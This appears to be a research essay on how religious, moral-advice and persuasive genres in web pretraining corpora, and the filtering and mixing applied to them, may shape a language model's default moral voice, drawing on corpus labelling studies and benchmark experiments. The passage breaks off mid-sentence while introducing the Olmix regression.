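# How religious, moral-advice and persuasive text in pretraining data shapes a language model's default moral and religious voice

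## What genre and default voice mean, and how one could shape the other

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text, its pretraining corpus. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The corpus includes sermons, advice columns, opinion pieces and advertisements, most of which tell people how to live or what to want. People ask these models about grief, debt and marriage, and the answers have a moral tone. To find out how much of that tone comes from those texts, we first need to define genre and default voice.

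### From web page to assistant

Most of the text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been saving web pages since 2008. Its archive is free to use and had passed 9.5 petabytes when Baack (2024) described it for Mozilla in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*. The archive is not a fair sample of the web. The crawler prioritises sites that many other sites link to, English dominates, and some large publishers block it. A parish newsletter that nobody links to is presumably unlikely to be included. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech because some researchers study it, so developers do not train on the raw archive.

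Developers first run the raw crawl through a quality filter, a classifier that scores documents and keeps those with high scores. They also choose how much of each part of the corpus the model trains on, which is called mixing. Both steps can change how many sermons the model trains on, so a count of sermons in the raw crawl is weak evidence of that number.

Pretraining on the finished corpus produces a base model, which continues text. Given the top half of a recipe, it will write the rest. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, note that a base model will already act as a rough assistant if its input looks like a conversation with somebody helpful. One early set-up did this by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by changing the model itself,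 using example conversations and rewards for the replies that raters prefer.

### Topic, genre and voice

A text's topic is what it is about, and its genre is the kind of text it is, defined by purpose and situation. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labelled 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text by both, using 24 topics and 24 "formats", their word for genre. The two sets of labels were nearly independent. Their normalized mutual information was about 0.10, on a scale where 0 means one label gives no information about the other and 1 means it determines the other. When the team clustered pages by similarity, the clusters matched topic (0.46) much more closely than format (0.13). A developer who explores a corpus by clustering will therefore find religious text easily but may never notice sermons as a distinct genre.

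Linguists call genre "register". *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme with nine main registers, and one document can carry several labels. Sermons fall under Opinion, along with reviews and opinion blogs, while advertisements fall under Informational Persuasion. The scheme wasn't designed for studying moral voice, so some texts fit it awkwardly.

An encyclopedia entry on prayer is easy to classify. Its topic is religion, its genre is reference writing, and it contains no instruction to pray.

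A sermon about debt is harder to classify. Wettig and colleagues instruct their classifier to label a page by its main subject, whatever its form. In their example, a book excerpt about a first date goes under Social Life instead of Literature. By that rule, a sermon with a page on credit cards and two verses of Proverbs could well be labeled Finance & Business. Its format is also unclear because their list has no class for sermons. A transcript would probably count as Audio Transcript, and a text on the preacher's own site as Personal Blog. Deleting the Religion topic from a corpus may therefore remove the encyclopedia entry but keep this sermon.

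An advertisement for a retreat is easy to classify by genre because it is written to sell something. Its topic could be Religion (which includes spirituality), Health (which includes wellness) or Travel, but the scheme allows only one. A line such as "you owe it to yourself" makes a moral appeal whichever topic is chosen.

A secular advice column may borrow religious phrases such as "your calling", "a sin to waste it" and "forgive yourself", so words alone do not show whether the columnist writes from a religious outlook. How religious such text appears depends heavily on the method used to judge it. Beijen, Pieterse and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse*, searched more than 880,000 sentences from the websites of environmental organisations. A list of religious terms flagged 1.5% of the sentences from secular groups, while two language models, told to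 judge meaning and ignore mere description, flagged 0.4% and 0.5%. The list flagged farmland "devoted to raising animals" but missed a line from Psalm 121 that contains none of the listed words, which both models recognised. In trials, however, one of the models kept classing "Mother Earth" as non-religious, and the researchers disagreed.

A model's default voice is the moral or religious framing, vocabulary and stance it uses when the user hasn't asked for any. A user who asks "Should I lend my brother money again?" hasn't asked for a religious framing, while one who asks "What does the Bible say about lending to family?" clearly has. "I'm a deacon and my brother wants money" is an intermediate case, and is probably best left out of any test because the user has already supplied a frame. An answer that mentions only boundaries and self-care has a default voice as much as one that quotes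 Proverbs.

In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) test 27 models in a way that comes close to this definition. They ask each model 150 everyday questions that are not about religion, with no standing instructions from a developer, and check whether the answer mentions any religion, religious practice or religious leader. The models mentioned religion less than surveyed Americans expected. The check measures vocabulary, so a suggestion to meditate gets full marks, and an answer that recommends prayer scores the same as one that dismisses it.

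### What a model could take from a sermon

Suppose a corpus contains ten thousand sermons on debt. A model trained on it might learn what preachers teach about borrowing. It might learn to write such a sermon on request. It might also start to sound like a sermon when nobody asked for one. Or it might adopt the sermons' stance and treat debt as a moral failing rather than a cash-flow problem. The stance is the hardest of these to detect because the model could express it in entirely secular words.

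A model can know about a subject yet rarely write about it unprompted. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave sixteen models minimal openings such as "Actually," and let them continue without the chat template, the formatting that marks an input as a conversation. GPT-OSS, a family of models from OpenAI, wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, yet it is not clearly worse than the others on tests of legal reasoning. Religious text made up 4.6% of what the DeepSeek models wrote and under 0.05% for GPT-OSS, but that gap does not by itself show that the models differ in what they know about religion. With the template in place, the same openings often drew a short question about what the user wanted, so a habit that appears in free-running text may not appear in a chat.

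A model can also learn to imitate a kind of text without learning a stance. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model on text labelled by source. Given the opening words "A knife", it wrote a scene of terror under the label for horror stories and a satisfied customer's four-star review under the label for product reviews. The team also used the model to find which labels made a given sentence most probable. For a sentence opposing votes for women, the top two were Reddit's forums on Christianity and on atheism. Those forums hardly share a stance, so the model had learned where the sentence tends to occur, which is different from learning what to think of it. Presumably people argue about such claims in both forums, and Keskar and colleagues note that competing claims often turn up in the same contexts.

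Still, what a model learns from one kind of text can affect how it writes in another. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training had included no examples of it doing so. *Story Imprinting* (2026) similarly reports that an assistant can take on the traits of human characters after further training on third-person stories about them. Both experiments used concentrated, purpose-made text, so they don't show whether ordinary sermons scattered through trillions of tokens have the same effect.

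### Why overall share is a poor guide

It is tempting to reason that if sermons make up 5% of the corpus, they contribute 5% of the model's moral voice. But a base model continues the text in front of it. Half a page of computer code leads to more code, however many sermons the corpus holds. What counts is how probable each genre is given the prompt. Written out, the model's output is a mixture:

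P(answer | prompt) = sum over genres of P(answer | genre, prompt) × P(genre | prompt)

Bayes' rule gives the weights:

P(genre | prompt) is proportional to P(prompt | genre) × P(genre)

P(genre) is the genre's share of the corpus, and P(prompt | genre) is how often text like the prompt occurs within that genre. This table uses the prompt "My brother has asked me for money again" as an example, and all its numbers are invented.

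| Genre | Share of corpus | Relative likelihood of the prompt | Product | Weight in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sermons | 5% | 4 | 20 | 50% |
| Advice columns | 1% | 10 | 10 | 25% |
| Advertisements | 10% | 1 | 10 | 25% |

This calculation ignores the other 84% of the corpus, on the assumption that such a sentence almost never occurs there. Advice columns make up 1% of the text but supply 25% of the answer, the same as advertisements, which make up 10%. If half the sermons are removed, the products become 10, 10 and 10, and each genre gets a third. The sermons' weight falls only from 50% to 33%, and advice columns gain influence even though none were added.

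A longer prompt shifts the balance again. If the user adds a second sentence that is independent of the first and has the same likelihood ratios, the likelihoods become 16, 100 and 1. Advice columns rise to 53%, sermons fall to 42%, and advertisements nearly vanish. So a genre's share should matter most when the prompt is bare, and default voice is usually tested with bare prompts. Small details can also matter. When Keskar and colleagues deleted the full stop from "Global warming is a lie.", Reddit's conspiracy forum dropped out of the top three sources.

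Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same kind of mixture, with a hidden "concept" behind each document in place of a genre. They proved that as a prompt accumulates examples, the weight concentrates on the right concept, provided the concepts are distinct enough. The proof assumes that the model fits its training data perfectly and that a simple random process generates each document, neither of which is guaranteed for a model trained on real web text. The experiments used a small artificial corpus.

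In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026), the hidden variable is the speaker, with that speaker's beliefs, emotions and goals. Using genre as the hidden variable instead is an adaptation, and it could be wrong. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A minister, for example, may express the same values in sermons, blog posts and letters to the council. If a model ties moral stance to speakers, it could still learn much of the minister's outlook from the other documents after the sermons are deleted. Deleting the sermons should have a larger effect if the model ties stance to genres.

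### The claim as four premises

The claim that these genres shape an assistant's default voice needs all of the following to be true:

1. The genres are present in quantity in the text the model trains on.
2. The model learns their stance as well as their content.
3. Its unprompted answers draw on them.
4. Post-training leaves the result in place.

A count could refute the premise about quantity if it showed almost no sermons, advice or persuasion in the corpus after filtering and mixing. A small share would not refute it, as the worked example shows. A figure for topic does not establish the premise either. Religion accounts for 4.8% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled, but that figure includes encyclopedia entries and may leave out sermons on other topics, such as debt.

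One could test whether a model learns a text's stance along with its content by training two models on the same religious subject matter, one on reference articles and the other on sermons. If both then judged everyday dilemmas alike, the second model would have learned only facts and phrasing from the sermons.

Removing all sermons from the pretraining data tests whether the model's unprompted answers draw on them. The premise fails if the resulting model gets worse at writing a sermon on request but answers the question about the brother as before. A full answer would need the same test for advice columns and advertisements, which together have half the weight in the invented example.

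The evidence on post-training is mixed. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, and adding it pushes the output towards that trait. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early in pretraining still steer the finished assistant, and post-training "only tunes its volume". This suggests that the assistant inherits traits from pretraining, although post-training could still suppress a trait entirely. Kang and colleagues instead emphasise how post-training narrows the mixture. They argue that it makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the prompt, so the weights in the mixture no longer change with the question as they do in a base model. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. For the post-trained versions, their own replies were highly predictable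 and human replies much less so, while for the base models the two were about equally predictable.

These findings are compatible if post-training selects one of the voices learned in pretraining and keeps it stable. Then the pretraining corpus limits which voices are easy to produce, and developers' later choices determine which of them users hear. The cleanest way to refute the claim that pretraining text shapes the default voice would be to give the same post-training to two base models trained on very different amounts of religious and advice text. If both assistants ended up with the same default voice, the claim would fail for assistants, even if it held for the base models.

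## How much religious, advice and persuasive text English corpora contain

About one token in twenty of cleaned English web text comes from a page about religion, and about one in seven from a product page, spam or a short advertisement. Sermons and moral advice are harder to count because the scheme that produced those figures has no category for either. Their amounts have to be estimated, and a small change in assumptions can change an estimate by half.

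### How the web got its labels

Early pretraining corpora such as the Pile combined named sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and a book collection called BookCorpus. Anyone could see which sources they contained, but the label "Reddit" covers both a prayer group and a forum about graphics cards. C4, a 2019 corpus of 160 billion tokens, instead consists of Common Crawl text cleaned with simple rules. Newer open corpora apply the same approach to trillions of tokens, and Wettig and colleagues point out that recent ones came with no summary of their contents.

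The team developed categories for describing such a corpus, starting from a volunteer-built web directory, Google's advertising categories, Wikipedia's subject tree and a list of the most common sites. They then had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, sort sample pages and revised the definitions after reading its answers. They combined comment sections and discussion forums because models had trouble telling them apart. They also wanted a short list with a reasonable amount of text in every category, so they grouped recipes with tutorials. That preference probably explains why sermons and advice columns have no category of their own.

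Labelling the whole corpus with the large model would have taken far too much computation, so the team trained two small classifiers to imitate it, one for topic and one for format. Each has 140 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against the large model's 405 billion. The classifiers were trained first on a million pages labelled by a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 labelled by the large one. They learned the large model's probabilities for all 24 categories, so if it split a page's probability among several categories, they learned that split. Each classifier assigns a page the most probable category based on its text and web address.

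The corpus began as 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. Rules that remove web debris, and then deduplication, cut it to 200 billion. The team calculated the shares below before applying any quality filter. They are still not shares of the open web, because the cleaning had already discarded 88% of the tokens and may well have discarded some kinds of page more than others.

### What the shares cover

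Religion makes up 4.8% of the corpus, or 9.6 billion tokens. That is slightly more than Science & Technology (4.1%) and level with Social Life, which covers family, friends and relationships. Politics, which includes social issues and activism, makes up 7.9%. The Religion label does not distinguish between faiths or between devotion and criticism, so it includes both a vicar's Easter message and a blogger's account of leaving her church.

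Personal Blog is by far the largest format, at 22.9%. It is defined as pages that typically relate one person's experiences and opinions, so it presumably contains a good deal of everyday moralising, along with posts on subjects such as holidays and knitting. Professional opinion writing, such as editorials, falls under Nonfiction Writing (6.6%), which also includes essays, obituaries and memoirs.

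Product Page (11.5%) and Spam / Ads (2.2%) together make up 13.7%, a reasonable estimate of commercial persuasion. This total includes some text that does little selling, because university course descriptions count as product pages and the spam category also covers pages with no apparent purpose. It leaves out persuasion by organisations. A charity's press release counts as organisational news (3.4%), and its description of itself counts as an organisational "About" page (1.7%), a category whose definition includes a note about self-promotion. The total also leaves out campaigning editorials, which count as Nonfiction Writing.

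Advice is spread across even more formats. A newspaper advice column probably counts as Nonfiction Writing. A request for advice counts as Q&A Forum (0.8%) on Quora and Comment Section (8.3%) on Reddit, and a wikiHow page on how to apologise counts as Tutorial (3.6%). Those four formats add up to 19.3% of the corpus, but most of that text must be about other subjects, such as phones, football and recipes. The portion that also falls under the Social Life topic is a better guess at the amount of personal advice, and the corpus-wide statistics allow a rough estimate of it.

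### Estimating religious blogs

Because topic and format are nearly independent in this corpus, the share of a combination should be close to the product of the two shares. For religious personal blogs that gives:

4.8% × 22.9% = 1.1%

Out of 200 billion tokens, 1.1% is 2.2 billion. Multiplying topic and format shares in the same way gives 0.9%, or about 1.9 billion tokens, for Social Life text in the four advice formats, and 0.12%, or 240 million, for religious audio transcripts. The transcript figure is the closest of these to a measure of preaching, but it is probably the least reliable, because the calculation assumes that topic and format are independent, and churches routinely post recorded sermons.

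Near-independence describes the average over all 576 combinations, and a single combination can depart from it. Wettig and colleagues measure the departure for each pair with normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). It is 0 when a topic and a format occur together exactly as often as independence predicts, and 1 when neither occurs without the other. If p is the true share of the combination, the definition is:

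NPMI = log(p / (topic share × format share)) / log(1 / p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (topic share × format share)^(1 / (1 + NPMI))

Most pairs have NPMI values close to zero, but even a small NPMI can change a small share considerably. An NPMI of 0.1 would raise the estimated share of religious personal blogs from 1.1% to 1.7%, and −0.1 would lower it to 0.7%, a range of 1.3 to 3.3 billion tokens. The labelled corpus has been released, so a direct count of the pages with both labels could replace the estimate.

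Even an exact count of religious text would only approximate the amount of preaching, because many religious blogs are about choir rehearsals or church history, and sermons on subjects such as debt may not be counted as religious.

### What labelling errors do to a small share

The small classifiers chose the same label as the large model on 93.5% of test pages for topic and 91.8% for format. Agreement fell to 87.1% on the weakest topic category and 80.5% on the weakest format category. These tests included only pages where the large model gave its first choice a probability of at least 75%, which excluded 14% of pages for topic and 21% for format. Sermons about debt are likely to be among the excluded pages. When the researchers shuffled the order of the categories and examples in the large model's instructions, it repeated its own label on 98% of the test pages for topic and 97% for format.

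An accuracy above 90% sounds comfortable, but for a small category much depends on how often the classifier puts other pages into it by mistake:

measured share = (hit rate × true share) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true share))

The hit rate is the fraction of religious pages that get the Religion label, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of all other pages that get it. If Religion is the weakest topic, its hit rate is 87.1%. If the 6.5% of other pages that are mislabeled are spread evenly over the 23 wrong topics, the false-alarm rate for Religion is 0.28%. A measured share of 4.8% then implies a true share of 5.2%. With a false-alarm rate of 1% instead, the true share is 4.4%. In both cases, correcting for labeling errors changes the Religion total by less than half a percentage point.

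The estimate for religious personal blogs is much more sensitive to classifier errors. If the two labels are independent, religious personal blogs make up 1.1% of the corpus and secular ones 21.8%, about twenty times as much. If the topic classifier wrongly labels 1% of the secular blogs as Religion, it adds 0.22 points to the 1.1%, an error of a fifth. At 5%, the measured category would roughly double. The count would also miss some religious blogs, because both labels have to be right. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, 86% of these blogs would get both labels at the average accuracies, but only 70% at the worst-category accuracies. Anyone who counts the overlap directly should therefore check a few hundred of the pages by hand before trusting the result.

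All of these accuracies measure agreement with a language model. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, compared models with people on a similar task. Six people labelled 1,150 web pages, three of them on each half, for subject, format, depth of reasoning and educational level. The team scored agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

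kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Averaged over the four kinds of label, agreement ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of people and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and a model, and was 0.81 between two models. Every person agreed more with the models than with the other people, which Hojel and colleagues take as support for using models as the reference. That seems reasonable for labelling many pages cheaply. But the high agreement between models could also come from shared tendencies, and the low agreement between people suggests that many pages have no clearly correct label. People may agree more about a page's subject than the average implies, because the average also includes depth of reasoning and educational level, which are matters of judgement.

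### A scheme that has a place for sermons

Myntti and colleagues used a register scheme that puts sermons under Opinion to classify the English part of HPLT version 2, a collection of web text from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. They chose the deduplicated version, without further cleaning, because cleaning might remove some registers more than others. In that respect, their counts should be closer to the raw web than those of Wettig and colleagues.

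The classifier that produced the labels was trained on CORE, a corpus of web pages sorted by register. It scores each register separately and assigns every one that scores at least 0.4, so a document can have several registers, one or none. Opinion has 416 billion tokens, and Informational Persuasion, which covers advertisements and commercial sites, has 421 billion. Narrative, which includes news and many blogs, has 545 billion, and Spoken, which includes speeches, has 32 billion.

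These counts don't give each register's exact share of the corpus. The nine main registers add up to 2,849 billion tokens, of which Opinion would be 14.6% and Informational Persuasion 14.8%, but this total counts text with several labels more than once and leaves out text with no label. For example, suppose that out of ten pages of equal length, three are labelled Narrative only, one is Opinion only, two are both and four have no label. Opinion then accounts for three of the eight labels (37.5%), three of the six labelled pages (50%) and three of all ten pages (30%). Correcting for overlapping labels raises Opinion's share, while including unlabelled text lowers it, so the true share could be above or below 14.6%.

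Description, a subregister of Informational Description, has 781 billion tokens, while its parent has only 695 billion. The register and subregister counts therefore cannot be parts of a single total.

The full CORE scheme also has subregisters for religious blogs or sermons and for advice, the two categories that matter most here. Myntti and colleagues trained models on only two subregisters, Description and News, so their list of dataset sizes doesn't include sermons or advice. Opinion's 416 billion tokens would normally be an upper limit on both. The Description figure makes even that limit unreliable, and it would be loose anyway because Opinion also includes product reviews and political blogs.

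The two schemes roughly agree on persuasion. The naive figure for HPLT is 14.8%, close to the 13.7% that Product Page and Spam / Ads make up in the other corpus. Different teams produced these figures with different categories, classifiers and cleaning, so the agreement is some evidence that commercial text makes up about a seventh of the English web after deduplication. HPLT's Opinion category has no equivalent in the other scheme, which spreads opinionated text over blogs, editorials, reviews and comments.

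### Counting by library subject

Essential-Web, a dataset from Essential AI, contains 24 trillion tokens of English text on 23.6 billion web pages. Each page has a subject code from the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey library system, and codes that begin with 2 mean Religion. Each page also has two format labels, one from the list of 24 that Wettig and colleagues drew up and another from a list with a separate type for promotion and advertising.

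This scheme is better suited to finding sermons for two reasons. A page can have a second subject code, so a sermon about debt can count under both religion and economics. The codes also have three digits, and 252 is the Dewey number for the texts of sermons. But a count of sermons would be less reliable than a count of religious pages, because the labelling model and two reference models agree less on all three digits (kappa 0.63) than on the first (0.88).

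Hojel and colleagues used their labels to extract text on mathematics, programming, science and medicine, and found that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. If religion's share is close to the 4.8% found in the smaller corpus, there is about ten times as much text about religion as about mathematics, and Essential-Web contains more than a trillion tokens of it. This is an extrapolation, because the two corpora were cleaned differently. The labels are public, so a short database query would give the actual share, and adding a filter for format would find religious blogs.

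In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of 1,075,899 volumes that Google digitised from Harvard's libraries. They sorted it by the top level of the Library of Congress classification, which puts philosophy, psychology and religion in a single class. That class holds 124,617 volumes, or 11.58% of the collection, behind only literature and law. The share is 12.4% if we exclude the volumes, about 7% of the total, that had too little catalogue information to classify. Neither percentage measures religious books alone, because the class also includes philosophy and psychology.

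The classifier used catalogue entries such as title, author, year and language, not the text of the books. It could therefore have put a book of moral essays with an uninformative title in almost any class. It matched the existing class on 97.8% of 1,000 records held back for testing. Cargnelutti and colleagues caution that this figure measures how well the classifier reproduces the catalogue's patterns, and that librarians have not reviewed the results volume by volume.

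The count is also in volumes, which average about 231,000 tokens each. If books in this class are of average length, the class holds roughly 29 billion tokens, three times the religious text in the 200-billion-token web corpus. English accounts for only 44% of the collection's tokens, so the English part of the class might be 13 billion. That is a large addition to a small web corpus, but a tiny amount compared with the trillion or so tokens of religious text that Essential-Web may contain.

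The age of the religious text may matter more than its quantity. About 61% of the volumes are dated between 1820 and 1920, so much of their religious prose is presumably Victorian or Edwardian. A sermon from 1860 addresses its readers very differently from a parish blog. The catalogue could not be used to count sermons, because it recorded a subject for 43% of the volumes but a genre or form for only 10%.

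### The figures side by side

In the table, "estimate" marks figures that assume topic and format are independent, and a dash marks a category with no figure in the counts described above.

| Corpus | Unit | Category | Share or amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web corpus of Wettig and colleagues | Tokens | Religion | 4.8% |
| Same | Tokens | Social Life | 4.8% |
| Same | Tokens | Politics | 7.9% |
| Same | Tokens | Personal Blog | 22.9% |
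| Same | Tokens | Product Page | 11.5% |
| Same | Tokens | Nonfiction Writing, including editorials | 6.6% |
| Same | Tokens | Spam / Ads | 2.2% |
| Same | Tokens | Q&A Forum | 0.8% |
| Same | Tokens | Religious personal blogs | 1.1% (estimate) |
| Same | Tokens | Social Life in four advice formats | 0.9% (estimate) |
| Same | Tokens | Sermons; moral advice | No such category |
| HPLT version 2, English | Tokens, overlapping labels | Opinion, including sermons | 416 billion |
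| Same | Tokens, overlapping labels | Informational Persuasion | 421 billion |
| Same | Tokens, overlapping labels | Religious blogs or sermons; advice | — |
| Essential-Web | Pages or tokens | Religion (codes beginning with 2) | — |
| Harvard's Institutional Books | Volumes, all languages | Philosophy, psychology and religion | 11.58% |
| Closed laboratories' corpora | — | All of the above | Not public |

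The gaps have different causes. Essential-Web already has the labels, and anyone can count them. The scheme of Wettig and colleagues would need new categories, defined clearly enough for two readers to agree on them, before anyone could use it to measure the amount of sermons or advice.

Outsiders cannot see the text used to train the best-known assistants. Hojel and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose what their datasets contain, even when they release the trained model, and that the field is becoming less open as datasets grow. Essential AI labelled all 23.6 billion pages in about a week on 512 processors, a small job for a company that trains frontier models, so such companies may well have these figures already. Without those figures, the shares measured in public corpora are a reasonable guide to the web text that developers start from, but a much weaker guide to the final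 training data, which each company has filtered, mixed and supplemented with books and licensed material.

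## How filtering and mixing change those shares

A developer who starts from the web text in the last section must still choose which pages to keep and how often to use them. Those choices can raise religion's share from 4.8% to 8.1% or reduce it to below 1%. In the recipes described here, developers base them on scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers, so any effect on a model's moral or religious voice is a by-product.

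### What two common filters keep

FineWeb-Edu scores a page for educational value. Its developers had Llama-3-70B rate web pages, then trained a 110-million-parameter classifier to predict those ratings. DCLM-fastText scores a page by how closely it resembles a reference set made mostly of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. The score depends only on the page's words and pairs of neighbouring words.

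Wettig and colleagues ran each filter over their 200-billion-token corpus, kept the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens and counted the categories again.

| Category | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
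| Knowledge Article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Audio Transcript | 2.5% | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Product Page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Spam / Ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

Both filters cut the share of commercial persuasion by about two thirds. Product Page and Spam / Ads together fall from 13.7% to 4.6% under FineWeb-Edu and to 4.2% under DCLM-fastText. Nonfiction Writing, which includes editorials and essays, gains share under both, so the remaining persuasive text is more likely to argue for a position than to sell a product.

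Each filter keeps only 15% of the tokens, so a category can gain share and still lose most of its text. FineWeb-Edu keeps 25% of the religious text, cutting it from 9.6 billion tokens to 2.4 billion even as its share rises. It keeps 4% of the text about family, friends and relationships, cutting it from 9.6 billion tokens to 0.4 billion. DCLM-fastText keeps 18% of the religious text and 14% of the relationship text.

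Religious and relationship text have equal shares before filtering, but the ratio becomes about 6 to 1 under FineWeb-Edu and 1.3 to 1 under DCLM-fastText. In the mixture formula from the first section, a sixfold increase in this ratio multiplies the odds of religious over relationship text by six for any prompt. If the two had equal weight for a question about lending to a brother before filtering, religious text would have six sevenths of their combined weight afterward. This assumes that the pages the filter keeps resemble the ones it removes, which they probably don't.

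The DCLM-fastText shares are nearly the same in a much larger corpus. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) gives token counts by topic for five trillion tokens of web text from DCLM, a public corpus built with this kind of filter. Religion makes up 5.6%, Social Life 4.4% and Politics 12.2%, all within a fifth of a percentage point of the smaller experiment. The agreement shows that the filter behaves consistently, but not that the labels are right, because both teams used the same topic scheme.

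### Which religious pages are likely to survive

Wettig and colleagues report the filters' effects on topics and formats separately, so their figures don't show which religious pages FineWeb-Edu keeps. The format changes strongly suggest that it favors reference and academic writing about religion over blog posts, comments and transcripts. The share of Knowledge Article, the category for neutral reference writing, quadruples, and Academic Writing rises from 2.7% to 9.7%. Personal Blog, Comment Section and Audio Transcript all shrink.

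If the filter treats formats within Religion as it treats them elsewhere, religious blogs would go from about six times the volume of religious reference articles to about the same volume. The filter should keep an encyclopedia entry on prayer or a study guide to Paul's letters more often than a pastor's blog post about a hard week or the transcript of a sermon that urges more than it explains. A direct count could check this inference.

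Under the same assumption, religious audio transcripts, the closest available measure of preaching, would rise from 0.12% of the corpus to roughly 0.14% under FineWeb-Edu and 0.29% under DCLM-fastText. Personal advice, measured as Social Life text in the four advice formats, would fall from 0.9% to roughly 0.3% under FineWeb-Edu but rise to roughly 1.4% under DCLM-fastText. So filtering for likeness to chatbot conversations probably leaves a larger share of both sermons and advice than filtering for educational value.

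Category shares account for much less of DCLM-fastText's effect, however. The team trained models on pages chosen at random to match each filter's category proportions. This recovered 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average benchmark gain but only 35% of DCLM-fastText's, so much of DCLM-fastText's effect must come from which pages it picks within a category.

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so a higher figure means the model predicts the text less well. On held-out pages of ordinary, unfiltered web text, a model trained on unfiltered text scored 12.1. A model trained on text in DCLM-fastText's proportions scored 12.5, and one trained on the pages the filter selected scored 14.0.

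Social Life therefore keeps nearly its whole share under DCLM-fastText, but its tone may still change. Among pages about a quarrel between sisters, the filter presumably favours calm, well-organised ones that resemble a GPT-4 answer over furious forum posts. If so, it moves the corpus towards an assistant's voice before post-training begins. The experiments measured benchmark scores and perplexity, which would not show this change.

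Topic and format labels also leave out who is writing. As Wettig and colleagues note, *AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) used website creators' descriptions of themselves to measure how quality filters amplify and suppress speech across topics, regions and occupations. A similar audit could distinguish a self-described minister from a self-described scholar of religion, even when both write about debt. That distinction matters if a model ties moral stance to speakers more than to genres.

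### Mixing for benchmark scores

Filters change category shares as a side effect, while mixing sets them directly. Wettig and colleagues adapted a method called RegMix:

1. They trained 512 small models, each with 50 million parameters, on a billion tokens apiece. Each model had a different random mixture of topics.
2. They measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answers on benchmark questions.
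3. They fitted a regression that predicts this result from the mixture.
4. They searched for the mixture with the best predicted result, allowing no topic more than 6.5 times its original share.

They then did the same for formats. The regression's ranking of 50 held-out mixtures had a correlation of about 0.9 with their actual ranking.

The team looked for the best data mixture for each of two benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam-style questions on many subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short everyday passage. The two mixtures are very different.

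| Category | Original share | For MMLU | For HellaSwag | For both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 0.1% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 26.3% | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| Personal Blog | 22.9% | 26.4% | 31.5% | 19.7% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% |
| Audio Transcript | 2.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Product Page | 11.5% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% |

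Relationship text almost disappears when MMLU is the only target, but grows when HellaSwag is the only target. With both as targets, the corpus has 1.6 times as much relationship text as religious text, while FineWeb-Edu has only a sixth as much relationship text as religious text.

About two thirds of Religion's fall to 3.2% comes from Science & Technology taking up a quarter of the mixture, which leaves less room for the other topics. If those topics all shrank in proportion, Religion would end up at 3.7%.

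The share of a particular genre can change much more than the share of a topic. To combine the two sets of shares, the team drew each pairing of topic and format in proportion to the product of its shares, except where the corpus ran short. Religious audio transcripts should therefore make up 3.2% × 0.1%, or about 0.003%, of the mixture. That is about a million tokens out of 30 billion, compared with an estimated 240 million in the full corpus. Religion as a whole loses only a third of its share. Relationship text in the four advice formats rises from 0.9% to 1.7%, mostly because the mixture contains so many tutorials.

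Of the nine benchmarks the team used, Social IQa is closest to everyday moral life because it tests reasoning about social interactions. The combined mixture raised the average score from 51.6 to 54.6 but lowered Social IQa from 49.9 to 49.3. FineWeb-Edu raised the average to 54.2 and lowered Social IQa to 47.9. DCLM-fastText improved both. Differences of a point or two between models this small may be noise, and Social IQa measures whether answers are correct, not the voice they are written in. Still, a developer who looks only at the average could miss a decline on social questions.

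Developers can also combine the two methods, using a mixture to fix each category's share and a filter to choose pages within each category. This combination gave the best average scores in the experiment. Religion then makes up about 3.2% whichever filter the developer uses, so FineWeb-Edu no longer raises its share. But the filter still determines which religious pages are included.

### What the benchmarks leave undetermined

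Olmix, the method of Chen and colleagues, follows the same steps with a different regression. For each benchmark task *i*, it predicts a model's error from the shares of the categories:

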